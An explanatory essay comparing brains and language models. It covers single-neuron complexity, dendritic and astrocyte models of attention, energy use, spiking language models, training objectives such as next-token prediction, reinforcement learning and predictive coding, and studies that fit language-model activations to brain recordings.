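### One neuron and one artificial unit

An artificial unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as setting negative totals to zero. Comparing the number of units with the number of neurons makes sense only if each unit does about as much computation as a neuron. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) tested this by measuring how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron.

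The researchers simulated a large neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex in detail, including its branching shape and many kinds of ion channel. They fed it random input, recorded its voltage and spikes, and trained networks to predict both to the millisecond. They first tried the method on a simple textbook neuron that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold, and one artificial unit was enough. For the rat cell, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 units, which explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. The version published in *Neuron* in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the team's research centre in Jerusalem, gives a total of 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron.

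Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, one of the two main kinds of channel that glutamate opens at a synapse. AMPA receptors, the other kind, open whenever glutamate arrives, and in the simulation their current faded within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors pass much current only if the voltage of the surrounding dendrite is already raised, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks the channel. The effect of one input therefore depends on whether neighbouring synapses have been active. NMDA currents also fade slowly, with a time constant of 70 milliseconds in the simulation, so inputs tens of milliseconds apart can reinforce each other.

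With NMDA receptors, the order in which synapses are activated also matters. On a single dendritic branch with nine synapses, activating them from the tip towards the cell body gave a different response from the reverse order. A weighted sum that ignores time would give the same total for both. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the full cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted the cell's behaviour equally well. Without those currents, input to the far tips of the dendrites had almost no influence on when the cell fired.

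These results rule out a one-to-one match between artificial units and neurons, but they don't establish that a neuron is equivalent to 900 units. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, since training may have missed a smaller network that would work as well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that their networks were already close to full accuracy with four layers. The size of the network needed also depends on how precise the predictions must be. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found in 2003 that two layers were enough to predict a simulated neuron's output, but studies of that period predicted average firing rates, not individual spikes.

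A system can also be hard to imitate without doing anything useful. For example, a network might need many layers to predict every drop from a dripping tap. ELSC leaves open how much of the neuron's complexity the brain uses. A neuron also could not learn everything that a seven-layer network can. Beniaguev and colleagues note that learning in the cell corresponds to changing only the first layer of the imitation, because the later layers represent the fixed physics of the dendrites.

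Some of what dendrites do is plainly useful, though. *Dendrites and Efficiency* reviews experiments that found dendrites that respond most strongly to input just above their threshold and more weakly to stronger input. Such a dendrite can compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. Standard artificial units need two layers to do this.

In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether richer units make a whole network more capable. They replaced the units of an image classifier with branched units, keeping the number of weights equal. Each branch applied its own simple function before the unit added up the results. For example, eight ordinary units that each read eight inputs have 64 weights, and so do four units with four branches each, if every branch reads four inputs. The branched networks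 were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, provided they had at least a quarter as many units as the original classifier. Their advantage was that they passed fewer signals between layers. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern after removing 85% of the weights, and report similar conclusions for transformer-based networks. However, the branches had no memory of earlier input, so the experiment did not test the sensitivity to timing that NMDA receptors provide.

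### Attention in brain tissue

If dendrites can multiply signals, a group of neurons might compute something like attention. König and Negrello map queries, keys and values onto cortical pathways, but they relax several of the transformer's assumptions to make the mapping work.

| In a standard transformer | In the cortex, as König and Negrello treat it |
|---|---|
| Each head calculates an explicit weight for every pair of positions | Dendrites and changes in responsiveness favour some signals, without any explicit list of weights |
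| Each layer finishes in one step | Loops refine the result repeatedly |
| Later layers can't affect earlier ones during a pass | Higher areas send feedback throughout |
| Each head has its own matrices | Groups of cells within a column share their input but sample the context differently |
| Tokens are separate items | The items are features laid out on a continuous map |

The evidence for the mapping is indirect. The pathways exist and run in the directions it requires, and cells with long dendrites respond disproportionately when input reaches the tips and the base together. When an animal attends to something, the responses of the relevant cells change roughly as if multiplied by a constant. But many theories of context in the cortex predict these findings, and none of the findings shows columns matching queries against keys.

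Some of the concessions are large. For early sensory areas, König and Negrello suggest that fixed lateral connections serve as the table of attention weights, with synchronised rhythms as the gate. This largely gives up recalculating the weights for each input, which is what distinguishes attention from an ordinary connection, and the evidence that synchrony binds features together is poor. In their proposal, one query also goes out to many columns, whereas every position in a transformer makes its own. A language model attends mostly to earlier words, whose keys and values the software has stored. Columns that represent the present scene would need another way to keep the past available.

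Garavaglia and Giunti look for attention heads in the language regions of the temporal lobe. They suggest that inhibitory cells, and rapid changes at excitatory synapses, could let one signal set the strength of another. They say it is an open question whether the required organisation exists, but they predict that if the temporal regions hold the attention heads and the frontal regions do the rest, more fibres should run from temporal to frontal cortex than back, because the last layer's output does not need to return. In a standard design with N layers, the ratio is N to N − 1, which means 20% more fibres for a six-layer model but only about 1% more for a 96-layer model. A difference as small as 1% would be very hard to detect, and a larger one could have many other causes.

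*Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) gives a more exact construction. Astrocytes are star-shaped brain cells that do not fire spikes and signal mainly through changes in calcium. One human astrocyte can cover 270,000 to 2 million synapses. This reach could help with the softmax, which is awkward for neurons because it divides each score by a total over all the tokens, including earlier ones.

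Their network alternates between writing and reading. As each token arrives during writing, the synapses from a hidden layer to an output layer change according to

H ← H + (1/m) v φ(k)ᵀ

where v and k are the token's value and key, m is the number of hidden neurons, and φ is the hidden layer's response. This is a Hebbian rule, meaning that a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides are active together. The links from neurons to the astrocyte meanwhile accumulate the sum of all the φ(k). The function φ has to be such that the dot product of φ(k) and φ(q) is close to e raised to the dot product of k and q, which is the quantity that softmax needs. During reading, a query q passes through the same network. The synapses produce the sum of the values, each multiplied by its unnormalised weight, and the astrocyte's calcium level gives the total to divide by.

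In the "The bird sang" example, the unnormalised weights were 7.39 for "bird", 2.72 for "sang" and 1 for "The". The synapses would deliver the three values multiplied by these weights. The astrocyte's calcium would settle at a level proportional to the weights' total, 11.11, and weaken the synapses by that factor. This would give the same final weights as the softmax.

Kozachkov and colleagues support the scheme with mathematics, simulations and facts about astrocytes that make it possible. For instance, researchers have observed astrocytes in the hypothalamus scaling the synapses they cover by a common factor. An obvious difficulty is that calcium waves travel at only a few tens of micrometres per second. At 30 micrometres per second, a wave takes more than a second to cross 40 micrometres, and by then a reader has moved on several words. The network also needs a signal to switch it between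 writing and reading, and Kozachkov and colleagues suggest a neuromodulator such as acetylcholine. They also derive a version without astrocytes, so the mathematics can't show that astrocytes perform this function.

The network also stores all its keys and values in one matrix of fixed size, while a standard transformer keeps them separately for every token. Engineers use a similar arrangement, linear attention, to save memory. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *SpikingBrain2.0* that its limited capacity often hurts performance on long texts when the task needs precise retrieval. A brain that worked this way would have something like attention, but would lack a transformer's word-for-word access to its whole context window.

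### Energy

Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that the brain makes up roughly 2% of body weight and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. For an adult, that is about 20 watts. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including energy for idle machines and cooling. This equals 864 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in about 43 seconds. A person speaking at 150 words a minute would say about 108 words in that time.

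On these assumptions, the brain and the model use broadly similar amounts of energy for a short answer. The comparison depends on what one counts. The whole body uses about 100 watts, so it would use 864 joules in less than 9 seconds. Google did not publish the length of the median response. A model that works on a programming task for hours also uses far more energy than one that answers a single question. Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models on an older graphics processor can use as little energy per token as a person, or less. But his comparison accepts any model that scores at least as well as GPT-2, which is a very low standard.

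Energy figures per response leave out training. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* puts the energy used to train GPT-3, a small model by current standards, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as nearly 300 brains use from birth to age 20. However, many people can share one trained model, and 1,000 megawatt-hours spread over 10 billion responses is 0.1 watt-hours per response.

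In both systems, most of the energy for processing goes to moving signals. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated the energy used for computation inside neurons from the energy used for spikes and other communication. They estimated that computation uses 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. In their 2021 version, communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation. The ratio depends on the assumptions, but communication uses far more energy than computation in both versions.

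The imbalance can be far greater on a computer chip. Wu and colleagues cite estimates of 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching both from memory, about 64,000 times as much. At that rate, fetching Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights for a single token would take about 68 joules if each were a 32-bit number, enough to run a brain for more than 3 seconds. Developers reduce the energy used per token by storing weights with fewer bits and by processing many users' tokens together, so that one fetch serves them all. A synapse doesn't need this fetch because its strength is stored where the signal arrives.

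### Language models with spikes

Spikes could save energy in a machine because a part that receives no spike can stay idle. Early spiking language models copied few other features of biological neurons. In *BrainTransformers* (Tang and Zhu, 2024), the artificial neurons send 1, 0 or −1, and their voltage resets completely after every step, so they carry nothing over to the next. The model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 76.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Tang and Zhu describe its energy savings only as potential.

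*SpikingBrain* (2025) continues the training of existing models to produce two new ones, with 7 and 76 billion parameters. They match many open transformers with less than 2% of the usual training data, but that figure excludes the data used to train the original models, so it does not by itself show brain-like efficiency.

For the successor, Pan and colleagues converted Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer, into a 5-billion-parameter model that keeps on average more than 95% of the original's performance on general tests. They round each activation to an 8-bit whole number and turn its binary digits into spikes. For example, 5 is 0000101 in seven binary digits, so it becomes two spikes, which stand for 4 and 1, and five silences. To multiply 5 by a weight, the hardware adds four times the weight to one times the weight and skips the silences.

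The result is exactly what ordinary multiplication would give, so the 0.69% loss in accuracy must come from the rounding rather than the spikes. About 64% of the slots are silent. In simulations at a clock speed of 500 megahertz, a chip designed for this code used 46.5% less power than one that multiplied 8-bit numbers in the usual way. Such chips are not widely available, but Pan and colleagues provide a version without spikes for ordinary graphics processors. On texts of 4 million tokens, the model also takes a tenth as long as the original to begin its answer, but this gain comes from an attention method that needs less computation.

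In these models, spikes affect efficiency but add nothing to ability. This doesn't tell us what spikes do in a brain. There is no sign that neurons use binary digits, in which one spike counts four times as much as another because of the slot it occupies. Pan and colleagues also left out most of the dynamics of real neurons, which are hard to train at scale. Spikes with their natural timing may still help when the input consists of precisely timed events, as in the owl's hearing, but a benchmark of written questions would not reveal this advantage.

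## What each system learns to do

A network's wiring and signals affect what it becomes good at, and so do the changes to its connections that the learning process favours. Developers of a language model choose a quantity to raise or lower and write it into the training program. Nobody chose such a quantity for the brain, so neuroscientists have to infer what its learning improves.

### Next-token prediction

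Training starts with recorded text. When the model reads "The bird sang", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up p, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss for that token is −log₂ p bits. If the text continues with "loudly" and the model gave "loudly" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 2 bits, because 0.25 is ½ × ½ and each halving costs one bit. A probability of 0.5 would cost 1 bit, and a probability of 1 would cost nothing. For a text of T tokens, the average is

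L = −(1/(T − 1)) Σ log₂ p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where the sum runs over every position t that has a token after it. This average is the cross-entropy loss, and training changes the weights to lower it. (Programs usually take natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

A model gets a lower average loss from accurate probabilities than from overconfident ones. Suppose that "The bird sang" continues with "loudly" half of the time and "softly" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "loudly" 0.9 and "softly" 0.1 has a loss of 0.15 bits when "loudly" comes next and 3.32 bits when "softly" does, for an average of 1.74 bits.

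Predictions of single tokens also combine into predictions of whole texts. If "loudly" has a probability of 0.25 and "today" has a probability of 0.5 after it, the pair has a probability of 0.125, which is a loss of 3 bits. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a perfect next-token predictor could therefore generate any kind of text in the right proportions, including solutions that need planning. Training may not produce such a predictor, though.

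### Training on recorded text

Suppose that after "The bird sang", the model gives "softly" a probability of 0.6, but the text has "loudly". The model incurs a loss, and its next prediction starts from "The bird sang loudly". Engineers call this method, in which the model always predicts from the actual text and not from its own guesses, teacher forcing. It is efficient because a transformer that has the whole text in advance can make its predictions for every position in one forward pass.

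When people use the model, the software adds each token the model chooses to the input, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later tokens. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Critics often argue that errors must then accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a model with such a low error rate may have learned a good plan, and that additional software could catch its errors and backtrack.

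"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" argues that a worse problem can arise during training, and uses a small puzzle to show it. Several paths lead out from a central point, and only one reaches the goal. The model receives a list of all the connections, along with the start and the goal, and must write out the right path. The puzzle is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal. But after the first step, every point has only one onward connection, so a model that can see the correct path so far can look up the next point in the list. The model learns this shortcut and gets almost no help learning the first step, which is the only one that requires looking ahead.

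Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a transformer and Mamba, a network that doesn't use attention, on one kind of puzzle. Both failed on new puzzles of that kind, so the fault seems to lie in the training and not in attention. In some settings, the models succeeded when the two researchers trained them to predict several future tokens without seeing the earlier part of the answer.

### What prediction teaches

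Predicting the next token is a narrow task, but doing it well can require broad knowledge. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a medical record in which a bat farmer has a cough and then develops another symptom. A model can predict the record fairly well because "cough" and "fever" often appear together. To do better, it needs something like a theory of which disease the farmer has and how it develops, whereas the doctor who wrote the record only had to observe what happened. Sejnowski similarly argues in *Are brains and AI converging?* that better predictions require models of sentence structure, meaning and cause.

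This argument shows that knowledge of causes would lower the loss, but not that training will produce it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it further, on a few examples, to predict the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have learned this easily. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them did not resemble Newton's law and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

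*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to details of the design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. Their transformer then fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions, much as Kepler did. When they also restricted its attention to the last few positions, it came to represent Newtonian forces.

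Every version was trained to predict the next position, so the task did not determine which method the model learned. Liu and colleagues also gave the last version a strong hint, because in Newtonian mechanics the next position depends only on the most recent ones. Neither experiment shows whether a large language model understands gravity, since such a model is also trained on physics textbooks.

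The next-token prediction loss also does not measure whether a text is true. Suppose a third of the web pages that answer a question give the same wrong answer, and nothing earlier on the page reveals which ones. The loss is lowest if the model gives that answer a probability of one third. Nor does the loss measure how much an error matters. Mispredicting the dose in a prescription adds no more to the loss than mispredicting an adverb, if the model gave the correct dose and the correct adverb the same probability.

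### Post-training

Next-token prediction on general text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually train it next on examples of an assistant following instructions. This stage still uses the next-token loss, but on text that demonstrates the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning then changes the objective itself. The model writes its own answers, and a program or a second model scores each one. Training raises

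J = Σ p(y | x) R(y)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to prompt x, R(y) is the reward for that answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model that copies the web's proportions will average two thirds on the question that a third of web pages get wrong. To average 1, it must always answer correctly, even though this makes it a worse predictor of web pages. The model also now continues from its own earlier tokens during training, so its choices affect what comes next.

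Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, regard the loss of fidelity to the training data as a drawback and would prefer to keep a predictive model of the world separate from the part that chooses actions. Many developers evidently accept this drawback. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which helps other companies train models, told Big Technology that reinforcement learning had grown from probably less than a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in six months. These figures cover only one supplier's work and don't measure how much computing power developers use for each stage of training.

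In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper used the base version of GPT-2 to test the common claim that a language model "only predicts the next token". Given "who was the president in 1880", it named no one and invented details of a political career. Current chat models answer the question, in verse if asked. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Larger base models often do answer questions when the prompt looks like a quiz with answers.

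After reinforcement learning, a language model still produces a probability for every token. But that probability no longer estimates how often the token would come next in recorded text, because it also reflects which answers earned rewards. "It only predicts the next token" is therefore a fair account of what a base model learned to do, but for a typical model of 2026 it describes little more than the form of the output. One reader objected to Piper that every language model still predicts tokens and, plausibly, that almost all of its information comes from the base model.

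Even for a base model, "next-token predictor" describes what the model is trained to do, not how it does it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares the phrase to calling people survival-and-reproduction machines. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. For language models, Alexander cites a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares this with the line width by a kind of rotation.

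### Predictive coding

Alexander also argues that brains learn mainly by predicting their next sensory input, a claim based on the theory of predictive coding. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) describes the version of the theory that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. In this version, each area of the cortex maintains an estimate of what is causing its input. Feedback connections carry the area's prediction of activity in the area below, and connections in the other direction return the error, which is the actual activity minus the prediction.

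With only one number at each level, and without some terms that keep the values small, the updates are

Δr = k₁ [U(I − Ur)/σ² + (h − r)/s²]

ΔU = k₂ (I − Ur) r/σ²

Here, I is the input, r is the area's estimate, and U is a synaptic strength that converts the estimate into a prediction, Ur. The area above predicts a value of h for r. The terms σ² and s² measure how noisy the input and h are, and the noisier one has less influence. The rate k₂ is much smaller than k₁.

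*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) uses the example of an animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. In a simplified version, the light intensity is about twice the size, so U = 2. The animal expects a size of 3 but sees a light intensity of 10. Both noise terms are 1, and k₁ is 0.1.

The estimate starts at 3, which predicts a light of 6 and leaves an error of 4. The first update is 0.1 × (2 × 4 + 0) = 0.8, so the estimate rises to 3.8. The predicted light is now 7.6 and the error 2.4, but the estimate also exceeds the expected size by 0.8. The next update is 0.1 × (2 × 2.4 − 0.8) = 0.4, which raises the estimate to 4.2. Further updates raise it to 4.4 and eventually to 4.6, which is between the expected size of 3 and the estimate of 5 based on the light alone. If the light were noisier, with σ² =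 4, the estimate would settle at 4.

At 4.6, an error of 0.8 remains. With k₂ = 0.01, the synapse changes by 0.01 × 0.8 × 4.6, or about 0.04. The next time the animal sees the same light, the remaining error will be about 0.75. The same error thus corrects the animal's present estimate within moments and its knowledge of the world by a small amount.

Experiments support parts of this theory. Jiang and Rao describe cells in the rodent visual cortex that respond when what the animal sees does not match its running. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* reports cells that respond when an expected sound does not occur. Omissions are a useful test because the response can't be an ordinary reaction to a sound.

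Other results fit the 1999 model less well. The model implies that early visual areas should signal errors about the simple features they represent, such as edges. But *Feature-specific predictive processing* reviews studies in which even the earliest areas responded more to surprising high-level content and not to surprising low-level features. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* describes a similar pattern in mice. The model also implies that feedback subtracts what the brain expected. In *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1*, unexpected images produced extra activity, but predictable images did not produce less activity than neutral ones. The researchers suggest that feedback amplifies responses to the unexpected. The evidence is therefore better for error-like signals than for the subtraction the theory uses to explain them.

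### Reward and the body

An animal also needs to know which outcomes are good for it. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine cells signal a reward prediction error:

δ = R + γV(next) − V(now)

R is the current reward, V is the total reward that the animal expects from then on, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Let γ be 1, and suppose a monkey has learned that juice worth 1 follows a light eight times out of ten. When the light appears unexpectedly, expected reward jumps from 0 to 0.8, so δ is 0.8. δ is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the juice arrives and −0.8 if it doesn't. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine cells that behaved much like this. The cells fired at unexpected juice, came to fire at the signal that predicted it, and stopped firing when expected juice didn't come.

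Sejnowski proposes that the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that receive much of this dopamine, use these errors to learn sequences of actions such as a tennis serve. Many reinforcement learning methods for language models similarly subtract the expected reward from the reward an answer receives. In both cases, the error shows whether the result was better or worse than expected, but not what the right action would have been. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice fits better with a process that works back from a reward to its likely causes than with prediction errors.

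The state of an animal's body also affects what it finds rewarding. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats turned away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deprive the rats of salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before tasting the water again.

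Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) proposed that an animal's reward is how much closer its body gets to its ideal state. For an animal with an ideal temperature of 37 °C, warming from 36 to 36.5 would give a reward of 0.5, while warming from 37 to 37.5 would give a reward of −0.5. On this view, learning keeps the body within the limits it needs to survive. A language model's training reward is not tied to the model's own upkeep in this way.

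### Many objectives, or none

These proposals may be compatible. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) suggest in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* that different brain areas optimise different cost functions, the quantities that learning lowers. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces surprise in what the animal sees. The cost functions may also change with age, so that an infant learns simple visual contrasts first and faces later. An area might begin with a crude inborn rule, such as treating two dots above a line as a face, and use it to find examples from which to learn more. Marblestone and colleagues argue that general-purpose learning, however powerful, would not by itself teach a child the right things in the right order.

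People learning a language may also use more than one kind of signal. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared learners' brain activity with two models, one trained to predict the next token and the other trained with corrections to judge grammar. The prediction-trained model better matched the patterns the learners shared. Information related to feedback best predicted which learners would later generalise well. Like other matches between models and brain recordings, these are only indirect evidence.

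A more basic objection is that a brain may have no objective in the sense that a language model has one during training. Scientists can describe almost any process as optimising something. Marblestone and colleagues give the example of physical laws, which physicists often write as minimising a quantity called action. An object that follows these laws does not learn by doing so. To make their hypothesis more than a description, they claim that the brain has mechanisms that specify particular costs, and others that adjust neurons in many layers to reduce those costs.

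Even if each brain area has its own objective function, these functions may not add up to one for the whole brain. If area A learned to match the activity of area B while B learned to differ from A, progress on one objective would undo progress on the other, and the two areas might never settle. Some neuroscientists propose that the whole brain minimizes a single quantity, called free energy, which in simple cases amounts to prediction error plus a penalty for straying from prior beliefs. This proposal is very general and would not specify which predictions and preferences each area has.

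### The two kinds of prediction

Alexander describes sensory prediction as a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token prediction. The two differ in several ways.

| | Next-token prediction | Predictive coding, 1999 version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The next token in a text | Activity in the area below, down to signals from the senses |
| Levels with their own error | One, at the output | All |
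| Time span | One token ahead | The present input |
| What an error changes | The weights, during training | The present estimate quickly, the synapses slowly |

The predictions also differ in time span. In the 1999 model, "predicting" an image means reconstructing what the eyes are seeing now. In later versions, which Jiang and Rao also describe, each area also predicts its own next state, then corrects that prediction when the input arrives. Without using the input, the network can run forward on its own predictions, which might be useful for planning.

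Brains appear to predict over several time spans at once. According to Sejnowski, the cerebellum predicts the result of a movement before the movement happens, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the brain predicts up to eight words ahead. A language model's only target is the next token, but it may have to predict further ahead to get that token right. To choose between "a" and "an", for example, it needs some information about the word that will follow.

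The single error at the output comes from the choice of training objective, not from a limit of the transformer. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a loss for predicting the model's own next internal state. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) adds one for predicting the next "concept", an entry in a list that the model learns. Both keep the next-token loss. These additions bring the target closer to predictive coding, in which brain areas predict one another's activity, but a training program still calculates the errors and changes the weights.

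Errors also have a different role after training. If a user writes something unexpected, a standard transformer computes its next prediction from the text, including the new token. It does not calculate a loss or repeat its earlier layers until the prediction error shrinks. The new prediction may be quite different from the last one, even without an explicit error signal. Training could also produce weights that compare expected and actual tokens internally, but the architecture does not require this.

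## Whether the brain predicts words as a language model does

Much of the evidence that brains process language by prediction comes from comparing language models with brain recordings. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, and run a model on the same text. If the model's activations predict the recordings, the two systems have something in common, but researchers disagree about what it is.

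### How an encoding model works

The usual tool is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's internal numbers. Suppose a person listens to stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers run the same stories through a language model and save the vector that one of its layers produces at each word. For each voxel, they choose the list of weights w that minimises

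Σₜ (yₜ − w·xₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

yₜ is the voxel's activity at time t, and xₜ is the model's vector for the words heard a few seconds earlier, because blood flow lags behind neural activity. The dot product w·xₜ is the predicted activity. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The researchers then test the regression on sentences they left out when fitting it. Suppose its predictions correlate with the voxel's activity at 0.24. Some of that activity is noise that no model could predict, so even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1. Researchers estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, called the noise ceiling, by measuring how well responses agree when the same person hears a sentence twice, or when different people hear it. If the ceiling is 0.32, the normalised score is 0.24/0.32 =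 0.75. If researchers underestimate the ceiling, every model's normalised score will be too high.

An encoding model predicts a voxel's response from a weighted sum of a layer's activations, rather than pairing artificial units with neurons. The regression can mix thousands of activations in whatever proportions fit best and ignore the rest. A high score therefore shows that such a sum can reproduce much of the voxel's response, which is a weaker result than a match between the two networks.

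### The case for shared prediction

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three existing sets of brain recordings. The best transformers explained nearly 100% of the variance in responses to sentences that was not due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also fitted the recordings better, but models that were better at other language tasks did not. The team took this as evidence that prediction also shapes the brain's language system.

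In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues looked for predictions directly, using electrodes on the brains of nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a half-hour podcast. A word's vector predicted the brain activity recorded hundreds of milliseconds before the person heard the word. In a separate test, 50 people guessed each next word of the podcast, and how predictable they found the words correlated at 0.79 with the probabilities GPT-2 gave those words.

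In 2023 Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues compared GPT-2's activations with fMRI recordings from 304 people listening to stories. The activations predicted the recordings better when the researchers added vectors for words the listeners had not yet heard. The gain was largest for words about eight places ahead.

Language models also predict brain activity better than linguists' categories do. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of about 100 hours of natural conversation. In that study, vectors from Whisper, a transformer that turns speech into text, predicted brain activity far more accurately than lists of phonemes or parts of speech did. Vectors from an early stage of Whisper best matched brain areas that handle sound and movement, and those from a late stage best matched higher language areas.

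### Prediction or useful features

The figure of nearly 100% did not hold up well when Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same three datasets in 2024. Earlier analyses had split the material into training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as a training sentence. Brain signals drift slowly, so responses close together in time resemble each other whatever the words mean. A feature that encoded only closeness in time outperformed the language models. With stricter splits, the length and position of a sentence and the meanings of its individual words accounted for most of what the best model explained in the main fMRI dataset.

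Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth raised a different objection in 2022. They accepted that language models fit brain recordings well but doubted that a shared goal of prediction was the reason. Within a language model, the layers that best predicted upcoming words predicted brain activity less well than other layers did. Other properties also explained why some representations fit the brain better than others, and at least one explained it better than skill at prediction did. They suggested that language models fit because they capture a wide range of facts about language, which would be useful for many tasks.

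Earlier work by Antonello and Vo (2021), *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*, supports this reading. They compared 100 sets of features from networks trained on different language tasks, including translation and labelling grammatical categories, and placed the sets on a low-dimensional map based on how they relate to one another. A set's position on the map predicted how well it fitted fMRI recordings. Good features for modelling a brain can therefore come from networks that were not trained to predict the next word.

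Inés Schönmann and colleagues showed in 2026 that a system with no ability to predict can reproduce Goldstein's finding that brain activity reflects a word before the listener hears it, even though this finding seems harder to explain without prediction. When a listener hears "Statue of", the next word is likely to be "Liberty", so the features of the present words carry information about the next one. A regression can use this link even if the brain represents only what it is hearing now. As Antonello explains in *Language Models* (2026), Schönmann's team replaced the brain with two stand-ins: a set of random vectors, each fixed to a word, and a representation of the sound. Neither encodes future words, yet both appeared to reflect words before they occurred.

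Nastase and colleagues point out that the effect persists after researchers remove highly predictable word pairs and subtract what the vectors of the preceding words can explain. Schönmann's team found that such corrections do not remove the problem. Caucheteux's result may be open to the same objection, since words eight places apart in a story are also related. These findings do not rule out prediction by the brain. People read predictable words faster, and their brains respond less strongly to them, which is evidence for prediction that does not depend on encoding models.

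### When better predictions fit worse

A more direct test uses a model's probabilities instead of its activations. A word's surprisal, which is also its loss in next-token training, is high when the model gave the word a low probability. If the brain and the model make similar predictions, people should need more effort to process words with high surprisal. Using one number per word also gives the regression much less freedom to fit the data than using thousands of activations.

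In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) calculated surprisal with 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families. They used it to predict activity in the language areas of 78 people who listened to stories and two groups, of eight and six people, who read short passages. For both the stories and the passages, the fit got worse as the models got larger. When they averaged the recordings across people and ran a simpler regression, the trend remained significant for the stories but not for the passages. All 17 models date from 2022 or earlier, though Lin and Schuler expect newer and larger ones to fit even worse.

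Reading times show a similar pattern over a wider range of models. As models get better at predicting text, they at first get better at predicting where readers slow down, but beyond a certain point they get worse. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the reversal to models knowing and remembering too much. In the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", a large model might give the last word a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.15 bits. For a reader who doesn't know the fact, the probability might be 0.001, or about 10 bits. The model would then underestimate how much the reader slows down at that word.

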